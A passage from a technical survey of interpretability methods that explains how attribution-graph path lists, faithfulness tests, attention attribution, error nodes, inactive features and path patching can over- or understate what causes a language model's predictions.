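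In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sets of neurons are sufficient for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". For each template, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the top *k* on 40 new pairs. In each test, they set all the other MLP neurons to their average activation and let the rest of the model run.

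Their measure *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They compare the value for a set of neurons C with the value for the whole model M and the value with every neuron averaged out, ∅:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons restore the model's full preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues then do the reverse. They average out the chosen neurons, keep all the others, and calculate the same ratio, which should be close to 0 if the set has left out nothing important. (They call this second ratio completeness, but it has no connection with the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

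About 200 neurons, a tiny fraction of the model's total, gave nearly perfect results on both tests; the abstract gives the number as around 10². However, the attention layers were working normally throughout, and the measure covers only the choice between singular and plural, so these neurons may not be enough to make the model produce a verb at all.

A small set of neurons can still have many paths through it. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues removed edges instead of neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 edges per example. They needed around 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. The ten-layer graph from earlier has only 200 nodes but about 10^13 paths.

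Making a traced circuit readable can involve leaving out most of its neurons. In the paper's Texas example, the method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand because their descriptions were meaningful, and sorted these into six groups. Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This is good evidence that those five groups matter, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons would be enough without the other 234.

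Faithfulness can also exceed 1, for much the same reason that signed coverage can exceed 100%. If we remove the parts of the model that promote the wrong answer, the remaining parts promote the right one more strongly than the whole model did. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components so that the top *k* work well together for every *k*. Its method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, from almost nothing to the whole model, so a method that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. The winning circuits are very good at producing the right answer, but they don't behave like the original model.

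The paper acknowledges this problem and adds a second measure, which only checks whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. This measure can't exceed 1, and it gives more weight to small circuits. But it gives the maximum score to a circuit that is far more confident than the model.

### Six parts or 150

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show that a short, readable list can pass a sufficiency test and still leave out most of the mechanism. They studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each of the model's weight matrices, including those in the attention layers, into a sum of subcomponents, instead of training features to imitate the MLPs. Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The training favours splits in which only a few subcomponents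 matter on any given input.

The prompt was "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction likely when they removed all the others. They found a set of six, which form two pathways:

1. From "princess", two subcomponents in the first MLP pass information to two subcomponents in the last attention layer. These carry the fact that the subject is female to the position of "lost".
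2. From "lost", two subcomponents in the third MLP detect a verb and raise the probability of object pronouns.

In this explanation, one pathway supplies the gender and the other supplies the type of word. With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, well above its original value.

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder. If the other subcomponents really don't matter, we should be able to remove them in any combination and by any amount, not just all at once. So they also weakened them by random amounts, and then used an optimiser to look for the most damaging combination. When they repeated the search for a small set under these conditions, the set this time contained 150 subcomponents.

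| What happens to the unlisted subcomponents | "her" with 6 listed | "her" with 150 listed |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weakened in the most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part explanation falls below 0.0005 under the hardest test. Random weakening doesn't reveal this problem, and using random weakening in the search doesn't fix it, since a set of 14 subcomponents found that way also fell below 0.0005. The larger set reaches 0.443, which is much better but still below the model's own 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues say that even this graph doesn't quite capture all the relevant computation.

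The strongest routes are similar in both graphs. In the 150-part graph, the two largest positive attributions to "her" lead back along almost exactly the same two pathways, so a list of the top two paths would have found the six subcomponents. These subcomponents do matter, since removing the last one in the "princess" pathway from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his". But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, the short list misses the suppression of other pathways that would lead to different words. This omission has no visible effect when we remove everything outside the list, because the rival pathways are removed too and no longer need suppressing.

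A second prompt in the same paper weakens the objection that the hardest test is unfair because an optimiser might combine weakened parts into a harmful state that the model would never enter by itself. In that case, the collapse would reveal more about the optimiser than about the explanation. On the second prompt, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention subcomponents from the otherwise intact model cuts this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. The hardest test shows the same dependence, since removing those subcomponents from the graph cuts the probability to 0.021. The simple test, which also removes all the unlisted parts, doesn't show it, and the probability stays at about 1.000.

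The gap between six and 150 may be somewhat exaggerated because the search for the six-part graph penalized size much more heavily, with a weight of 1.0 compared with 0.09 for the larger graph. The rest of the objective also differed. A lighter penalty might have produced a larger set even without the harder conditions. The model is also very small, and the subcomponents aren't transcoder features, so the numbers won't carry over to a typical attribution graph. But the basic problem should carry over, because it comes from removing competing influences along with everything else not on the list. Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to affect much of the research that identifies important subnetworks by masking out the rest.

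### Predicting the model from the list

A sufficient list of paths may still be too long to help a reader much. Nobody could keep 800 paths in mind, even if they covered 80% of a graph and reproduced its output. A short list is useful if a reader can use it to predict what happens when the prompt changes or a step is removed.

The six subcomponents for "princess" pass some tests of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the prompt to "The lady lost her crown." and ran the model with the same six subcomponents at the same positions. It still predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895 when they removed all the other subcomponents. When they randomly weakened the others instead, the probability was only 0.275, so the explanation is more fragile on the new prompt than on the original one.

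For the male version, "The prince lost his crown.", the search again found six subcomponents in two pathways, one from the noun and one from the verb. The noun's subcomponents respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, so this pathway doesn't carry maleness specifically. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the "princess" prompt with the six subcomponents from the "prince" graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the male pronoun is the default unless something contradicts it, which neither short list of subcomponents shows by itself.

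The short lists also make the two prompts look less alike than they are. The six subcomponents for "princess" and the six for "prince" don't overlap, even in the verb pathway, where the word is the same. The larger graphs, which have 150 and 160 subcomponents, share 95 at the same positions. In the larger "princess" graph, the verb subcomponents from the short "prince" list feed into those from the short "princess" list. Each short list seems to contain a different part of the same pathway, so a reader who compared only the short lists could conclude that the model handles "lost" in two different ways.

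Arithmetic shows more clearly how much a reader can predict from a few paths. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that works out the final digit and two that estimate the size of the sum with different precision. Someone who knew this could predict that interfering with the final-digit path would change the last digit of 95 but not the tens digit. This happened when the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model confidently answered 98.

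The 8 is also the last digit of 9 plus 9. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 made the model answer 91, rather than the 92 we would expect if it were adding 6 to itself.

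## What path lists leave out

Even a list of every path in an attribution graph would leave out some causes of the prediction. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, has no edges into error nodes, and omits inactive features.

### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the graph, direct edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. From a path list, we could therefore learn that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

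The model probably predicts "Sally" by induction. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies that token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it earlier. Previous methods could show induction in two-layer models without MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards.

The missing mechanism is harder to guess in Ameisen and colleagues' other example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and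 interventions showed that these features were crucial.

A crucial feature can get no credit. Suppose an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the three options, and a "correct answer" feature raises B's attention score to 2 while A and C stay at 0. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1, gives B a weight of 0.79. Suppose also that full attention to B would add 5 to the "B" logit and that the other options add nothing. The head then adds 3.9. Without the feature, each option would get a weight of 1/3 and the head would add only 1.7, so the feature is responsible for about 2.3 of the 3.9. But the graph holds the weight fixed at 0.79 and attributes the whole 3.9 to the information copied from B.

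This could also explain why the word "National" has very little influence on the "DAG" logit in the acronym example. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, so a word with a low rank may still matter a lot.

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where attention wasn't central. They say that in many other cases their graphs are "essentially useless" because they don't explain how the model computes its attention patterns. Current work still freezes these patterns, including Hanna and Ameisen's 2026 study of planning.

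### Pairs of features

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to explain the attention scores. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the current position (the query side), x_k is the residual stream at the position the head might attend to (the key side), and W is a fixed matrix. If we write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error, we can multiply out the brackets. Every term then belongs to one query-side item and one key-side item, and the terms add up to the score. With 100 features on each side there are 10,000 pairs of features, so the researcher sorts them and reads the largest.

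It also helps to know which heads carried an edge. This is hard to work out with transcoders, because an edge between distant layers can combine billions of routes through heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which learn features of the residual stream, at every layer. They drew edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through a chain of heads, and the attention part of each edge is a sum with one term per head. But this method doesn't replace the MLPs as transcoders do, so effects across them are not linear, and an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the original prompt.

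In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt seem to combine two rules, attending to names in general and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads identifies Sally as an aunt by matching "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention patterns were frozen, which suggests that some heads compensate for others.

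In the World War II question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. They do this to some extent on any prompt, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that this validated the mechanism. They could only partly trace how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

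Another example shows how similar paths can lead to opposite answers. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges run from fairly generic features on "banana" to a feature that helps determine the answer, and the source features don't show why the answers differ. The cases differ in which attention heads attend to "banana", with one set doing so when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side moved attention from the first set to the second and flipped the answer to no.

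The method explains a head's scores, but the attention weight on each position also depends on the scores of the other positions. A score of 2 gives a position most of the attention if the others score 0, but very little if one of them scores 5. The terms for the other positions are available, but a researcher has to look through them by hand to find out why those positions received less attention.

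### Nodes for attention

We can also give attention its own nodes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) units, which are meant to separate behaviours that the original heads mix or share between them. In a 2025 version of the paper, they combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show anything more interesting.

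The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents them for Qwen3-1.7B. A path in one of their attribution graphs can pass through an attention node, and clicking the node shows the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs. Lin and colleagues show the Dallas prompt as an example. But the viewer lists these contributors in a separate panel, so a search over the graph's ordinary edges could still miss them unless someone adds them as edges.

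Replacing attention can also increase the error. Kamath and colleagues tried two related designs, a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and sparse autoencoders on the outputs of those layers. Errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. We should check the replacement score of a complete graph before reading its paths, because a path through an attention node is of little use if it soon ends at an error node.

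Two other methods study the original attention scores directly. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that the model writes at one token and attention reads at another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts, including some for binding, which links items that belong together. Binding may matter for the World War II question. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the model might tag "B" and "1945" as a group and use the tag to find the letter.

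### Content and control

We can also change how credit passes through the parts of the original model instead of adding nodes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content, the information a layer moves or transforms, from control, which determines how much of it gets through. In an attention head, the value is content, and the query and key are control. The MLPs in most current models have a similar split between a main signal and a gate that scales it.

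The method starts with the vector for the target token and carries it backward through both kinds of pathway, approximating the softmax as linear. A set of weights determines how much credit each pathway gets. The method produces a score for every token, head and neuron rather than a list of paths.

The best weights for content and control depended on what was being scored. On a set of factual prompts, scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50–70% of the weight on content, while scores for heads and neurons were most accurate with only about 20%. This suggests that an attribution graph, which includes only the content side of attention, could be fairly good at finding the important words but much worse at finding the parts of the model that act on them. Jantsch and colleagues use 50% for everything as a compromise.

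Jantsch and colleagues checked their scores against activation patching, which changes one component at a time and measures the effect. On a task about choosing the right name, the two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads among the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between their scores was 0.80, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attributed to the roughly 900 heads with hardly any effect. On the same task, ranking heads by the size of their activations did better in a test that removed and restored components (92.9 against 86.9).

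The method's main advantage is speed. On long reading-comprehension prompts, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. But because it targets a single logit, it misses heads that help the prediction by lowering the logits of other tokens.

### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, go further and list whole paths that include queries and keys. Their method, UNPACK, uses token embeddings, attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes instead of transcoder features. It needs one run of the model and no training or gradients.

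The idea is that attention heads and MLPs both work like a lookup. Each compares its input with a set of keys, turns the resulting scores into weights, and outputs a weighted sum of values. For a head, the entries in the lookup are token positions. For an MLP, they are neurons. UNPACK assigns credit for a prediction in the following way:

1. Give each component an initial credit equal to what it adds directly to the target logit, measured relative to the average logit. (The target can also be a difference between two logits.)
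2. Divide a component's credit among its entries, in proportion to how much each one added in the relevant direction.
3. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it.
4. Repeat until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Step 3 splits an attention head's credit equally among three branches. The key branch credits components that wrote to the attended position, in proportion to what they added to the attention score. The query branch does the same for components that wrote to the current position. The value branch credits components that supplied the information the head copied. If a head's entry has a credit of 3, each branch gets 1, and a component that supplied 40% of the score from the query side gets 0.4. An MLP has only one branch because its values are fixed weights.

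Each path records which branch it took at every head. In the World War II example, whatever wrote the "correct answer" signal could now get credit through the key branch.

The split into equal thirds is a convention that nothing in the model requires. Chen and colleagues tested sensitivity to other choices but not to this one. Jantsch and colleagues found different optimal weights for tokens and components, so a different split might change the ranking of UNPACK's paths.

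UNPACK also limits the cancellation problem that affects signed contributions. It divides by a number whose size is at least 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, rather than by the sum of the contributions themselves. In the earlier example, a feature received +100 and −99 and added 5 to the logit, so its two paths contributed +500 and −495. With UNPACK's limit, they would contribute about +3.1 and −3.1. These sizes are much more sensible, but they no longer add up to 5, so the total is not exactly conserved when contributions nearly cancel. Without the limit, the token scores were no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

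To keep the list manageable, UNPACK drops any credit below 10^−3 in absolute value. The threshold search on path strengths was exact because no step could increase a path's strength. In UNPACK, a single division can increase credit by up to 25%, so a dropped path's credit might have risen back above the threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can miss weak routes in deep models. The threshold doesn't affect their scores for whole tokens, which they compute without listing paths.

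#### Recovering a known circuit

The main test uses GPT-2 small and prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". Earlier researchers had used path patching, which changes what is sent along one chosen path, to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. In that circuit, Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads suppress it, and Name Mover heads copy a name to the output. Previous Token heads supply the keys for the Induction heads.

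Chen and colleagues started from the receiving heads in each known connection and ranked the earlier heads by credit in the expected branch. These are the results over 100 prompts:

| Receiving heads | Branch | Expected senders | Found | Median rank, first layer excluded | Median rank, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Query | S-Inhibition | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| S-Inhibition | Value | Duplicate Token | 95% | 1 | 1 |
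| S-Inhibition | Value | Induction | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction | Key | Previous Token | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The "found" column also excludes the first layer. The branches also show that S-Inhibition heads rank first among inputs to the Name Movers' queries but only tenth among inputs to their keys, where UNPACK found them 48% of the time. An ordinary attribution graph would merge or omit these query and key connections.

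However, the test starts from heads that earlier work had found. It shows that UNPACK can find the right inputs to a known head, but not that its strongest paths from the logit would lead a researcher to the circuit. Chen and colleagues leave open whether UNPACK can find a circuit without a comparison prompt.

#### Credit that stays when the task goes

Including the first layer worsens the ranks because its heads get a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues showed this with control prompts in which no name repeats, so there is nothing to suppress. They counted how often each head appeared among the inputs in the expected branch. On the control prompts, heads from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in layers 2 to 6 and about 15 points less often in layers 7 and 8. Other heads appeared at most 19 points less often, and the rate for first-layer heads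 hardly changed.

The credit shares show the same contrast. A Duplicate Token head in layer 3 supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the S-Inhibition heads on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The strongest first-layer head supplied 13.9% on the original prompts and 14.4% on the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer heads work like a bias term, adding much the same thing for any task. The top of a path list can therefore be full of components that would appear there for almost any prompt.

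A component that gets the same credit on both sets of prompts may still matter to the task. Two of the first-layer heads are Duplicate Token heads in the known circuit, and both appeared on 100% of the prompts in both sets. They write at every position whether or not a name repeats, so the control can't separate what they contribute to the task from what they do on every prompt.

A second circuit shows the need for a control more clearly. In prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small has to prefer endings above 32. Chen and colleagues checked four published claims about which components feed which. The best-placed member of each named group ranked in the top four when the first layer and the embeddings were excluded, and the median ranks were between 4 and 10 when everything was included. Individual components varied widely, with six heads that should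 feed one MLP ranging from 2nd to 31st. There is no matched prompt without the task here, so we cannot tell which of the steady contributors matter.

#### Other checks

UNPACK also scores how strongly each component affects later ones. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores predicted how much performance fell when Chen and colleagues cut the connection between two components. Rank correlations within layers averaged between 0.72 and 0.96.

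The UNPACK paper tested its token scores by removing words from 300 sentences, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. Removing the high-scoring words first did more damage in every sentence. The average difference in probability was 0.085, compared with 0.084 for the best existing method tested, so UNPACK is about as accurate as that method on this test.

The token scores also reflect the suppression of the repeated name. When the target is "Bob" rather than "Alice", the first "Bob" receives 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In the control prompts, a name in the second position receives 8.7% of the positive credit for predicting an unrelated name. Repeating "Bob" therefore removes the benefit a name normally gets from being copied.

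### Error nodes

A path traced backward can also end at an error node before it reaches the prompt, because error nodes have no incoming edges. We can't simply add these edges, because an error is the difference between a nonlinear MLP's output and the features' reconstruction of it. Unlike a feature's pre-activation, it isn't a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and the capitals mixed up. The model refused. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal. The model might have worked out what the request meant, or it might have reacted to the strange spelling.

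This failure is expected, since the transcoder was trained on little text like this and probably reconstructs it poorly. But it is a problem for safety research, where the prompts people most want to explain are often unusual ones that try to get around a model's defences.

Better transcoders reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares its cross-layer design with a per-layer one, allowing each 360 active features per token. Averaged over 100 prompts, the cross-layer design scores 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness. A variant that ended up with 289 active features did about as well on replacement as the per-layer design. Larger transcoders can cover more concepts, but Ameisen and colleagues doubt that theirs are large enough to have a feature for everything the model knows.

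Until transcoders improve, we can at least show which token positions the unexplained influence comes from. The influence matrix gives the total strength that starts at each error node, so we can add up these totals by position and print them next to the path list. This breakdown would reveal when the few words that matter in a prompt are represented only by error nodes, which a single replacement score might hide if most of the other words are ordinary.

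### Features that stayed off

An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and no path runs through it. This is usually convenient, because a transcoder can have tens of millions of features and only a small fraction are active on any prompt. But sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature stayed off.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and known answers suppress a set of "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are off when the prompt is about Michael Jordan and on when it is about the made-up "Michael Batkin". To explain why the model produces invented facts about an unfamiliar person, we need to find what switched these features off, but by default the graph leaves out inactive features.

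The omission can be abrupt. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +4 from the general form of the question, has a threshold of 2, and lowers the answer's logit by 1.5 for every unit of activation. A "known person" feature suppresses it:

| Input from "known person" | Activation of "can't answer" | Contribution of "known person" through "can't answer" | Drop in the logit if "known person" is removed |
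|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 2.1 | +2.85 | 2.85 |
| −2.1 | 0 | No path | 6.00 |

In the first row, the path has two negative edges and correctly shows that recognising the person supports the answer. In the second row, the suppression is slightly stronger and pushes the suppressed feature below its threshold, so the path disappears even though the "known person" feature has become more important. A path list can therefore miss suppression when it is complete, even if it would include the same suppression when partial.

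Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Researchers can then add a suspected feature to the graph even though it is off. Its incoming edges still add up to its pre-activation, so in the example we would see the +4 and the −2.1. Its outgoing edges would still be zero, so we would have to end the path there and work out separately what the feature would have done to the logit.

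This approach requires a good guess about which feature matters, or at least a second prompt that is likely to activate it. Researchers therefore lose some of the main advantage of attribution graphs, which is being able to explore them without a hypothesis. Choosing the second prompt is fairly easy in the example of known and unknown people. It would be much harder for the scrambled request, where we don't know which aspect of the prompt caused the refusal.

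Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on. In the second row of the table, removing "known person" would reveal the "can't answer" feature. But the search would miss an inactive feature if two active features were each enough to keep it off. If two features each contributed −2.5 to "can't answer", removing either one would leave a pre-activation of 1.5, below the threshold of 2, and "can't answer" would stay off.

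## When a high-ranked path is a cause

A path's signed contribution is how much of a logit came through that path. Its causal effect is how much the logit would change if we altered the path. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal in a linear system.

In the small graph with two embeddings and three features, the path e1→f1→f3→y contributes 2.5 to the logit. If we remove what e1 sends along this path and leave its other three paths alone, f3 loses 3 units of input and the logit falls by 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. The effect equals the contribution as long as no feature crosses its threshold. But features do cross thresholds, and the original model has other nonlinear steps that the local replacement model freezes, so a path can have a large contribution and a small effect, or the reverse.

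### Two cases where they differ

Suppose a feature t has a threshold of 4, and two paths each contribute 3 to its input. The total is above the threshold, so t is active with value 6 and adds 6 to the logit. Each path gets credit for 3. But if we remove either path, t receives only 3 and switches off, and the logit loses all 6. The effects of removing each path separately add up to 12, although the two paths together contributed only 6.

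If we instead start with both paths off and restore one, t still receives only 3 and the logit doesn't change. Each path's effect is therefore 6 when the other is on and 0 when the other is off. The credit of 3 is the average of these two effects, but no single change to a path moves the logit by 3.

In the second case, a feature f adds 5 to the logit and also suppresses a backup feature b, which would add 4 if f were off. The attribution graph has a path worth 5 through f. It has no path through b, because b is inactive. If we cut the path by switching off f, the logit loses 5 but gains 4 from b, so it falls by only 1. Someone who relied on this test might think the path was unimportant, even though it added 5 to the logit on the actual prompt.

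Real models probably contain such backups, as the compensating attention heads in the "Aunt Sally" example suggest.

The drop of 1 in the logit depends on cutting the path at f itself. If we block only f's direct contribution to the logit and let f keep suppressing b, the logit falls by the full 5. Both results are correct, but they are effects of different interventions, so we need a way to specify which influence we are changing.

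### Path-specific effects

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, dealt with this problem long before attribution graphs existed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore act on the disease directly or through the aspirin.

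Let x be treatment, x* no treatment, Y the outcome and Z the amount of aspirin. For one patient, the effects are

total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

For the direct effect, we give the drug but hold aspirin at the amount this patient would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken with it.

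Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet giving the patient the drug cures them. The two paths into t follow the same pattern when both are initially off.

We can also define a *controlled* direct effect by fixing the aspirin at a dose we choose. For this patient, this effect is positive at any dose that lets the drug work. In linear systems, the value we choose makes no difference, and the effects follow from the coefficients on the paths. In nonlinear systems, a path has a single effect only once we specify the state of the rest of the system.

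*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) studies effects along any chosen set of paths. To compute such an effect in a language model, we pick an original prompt and an alternative one, let the alternative act only along the chosen paths, keep the original values everywhere else, and measure the change in the output. If f is on for the original prompt and off for the alternative, the effect along f→y is −5 and the effect along f→b→y is +4. Switching f off entirely combines these effects, so the total change is −1.

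In medicine, these quantities are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Avin and colleagues therefore derive conditions under which researchers can determine them from experiments. But we can run a language model on both prompts, record every activation, and combine values from the two runs however we like. The remaining difficulties are choosing a sensible alternative prompt and coping with the number of paths.

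### Path patching

Path patching applies this idea to neural networks. Earlier researchers used it to find the 26-head circuit in GPT-2. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths in any network, and showed that the patched network's output is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a system without randomness.

Their running example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. An input x can reach the output by four paths. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of x, the network is

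output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

The rewriting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call Treeify copies every node that sends its output to more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input. Normally all four labels hold the same input. To test whether f1 uses what f0 wrote, we set x3 to the alternative input and leave the others unchanged.

#### Why a set of paths is not a subgraph

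We need the copies because we can't always pick out paths by keeping some edges and deleting others. Suppose we think only a→m→b and c→m→d matter. To keep these two paths, we have to keep the edges a→m, m→b, c→m and m→d. But those edges also form a→m→d and c→m→b, much as grouping features created a false route from Dallas to Sacramento.

Treeify splits m into two copies. The copy that feeds b receives the original value from a and the alternative value from c. The copy that feeds d receives the alternative value from a and the original value from c. Only the two listed paths carry information from the original prompt.

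If we test a list of paths by keeping their edges and deleting the rest, we also test every other path those edges can form. There may be far more of these than we listed, so if the test succeeds, the success may be due to the unlisted paths.

#### Testing an explanation of induction

Path patching can measure the effect of one path by changing only that path, or test a list of paths by changing every path not on the list. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly test lists. They measure the average size of the difference between the patched and original outputs, and divide it by the difference when they patch all the paths in question. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the proportion explained.

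The result can be below 0% if a list does worse than no list. It can also overstate a list's quality when the model is usually right and very confident, because an unrelated input then raises the model's loss (the penalty for giving the right token a low probability) so much that even a poor list scores close to 100%.

One study tested the textbook explanation of induction in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, using 100,000 passages of web text. According to this explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find the token to copy.

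In the simplest version, the induction head's value comes directly from the copied token, its query directly from the current token, and its key from the previous-token head. A second version adds paths that pass through first-layer heads while staying at the relevant token. For the key, it also ignores everything before the preceding token.

| Part of the explanation | Simplest version | Second version |
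|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

A score of 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The textbook paths are real causes, but together they explain less than a third of the behaviour by this measure. The extra paths help a lot because some first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads can also use. The explanation of the key improves much less, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take as a sign that earlier tokens matter as well.

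The measure is strict because it counts errors in either direction on every token. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about path lists in general. A few strong paths can form a convincing explanation, and each can pass an individual test, even when most of the behaviour depends on paths outside the list.

### Isolating Path Effects

Path patching needs someone to propose the paths. *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches for them automatically and measures the effect of each one in the original model. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs instead of features.

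For a path a→b→c→logits, IPE computes the change in what each node passes on. If x is a node's original input and f(x) its output, removing the path means

Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

The method adds Δc to the final residual stream and measures how the prediction changes. Each node gets its original input, changed only by what arrived along the path, so other paths stay as they were. The method needs to rerun only the nodes on the path.

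The first line has two versions. Zero ablation, shown above, removes the first node's output. Counterfactual replacement substitutes the output from a different prompt, so that Δa = f_a(x'_a) − f_a(x_a). We can apply the zero version to the two earlier cases:

| Path | Signed contribution | Change in the logit after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Either path into t | 3 | −6 |
| f→y | 5 | −5 |
| f→b→y | No path in the graph | +4 |

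Because the formula reruns each node, it can register a feature that would switch on, such as b, which an attribution graph cannot.

#### The search

IPE works backward from the logits. It scores each partial path as if the path began at the earliest node reached so far, and extends only the paths whose scores reach a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that extending a path never increases its effect. This is true of path strengths but not of effects in general.

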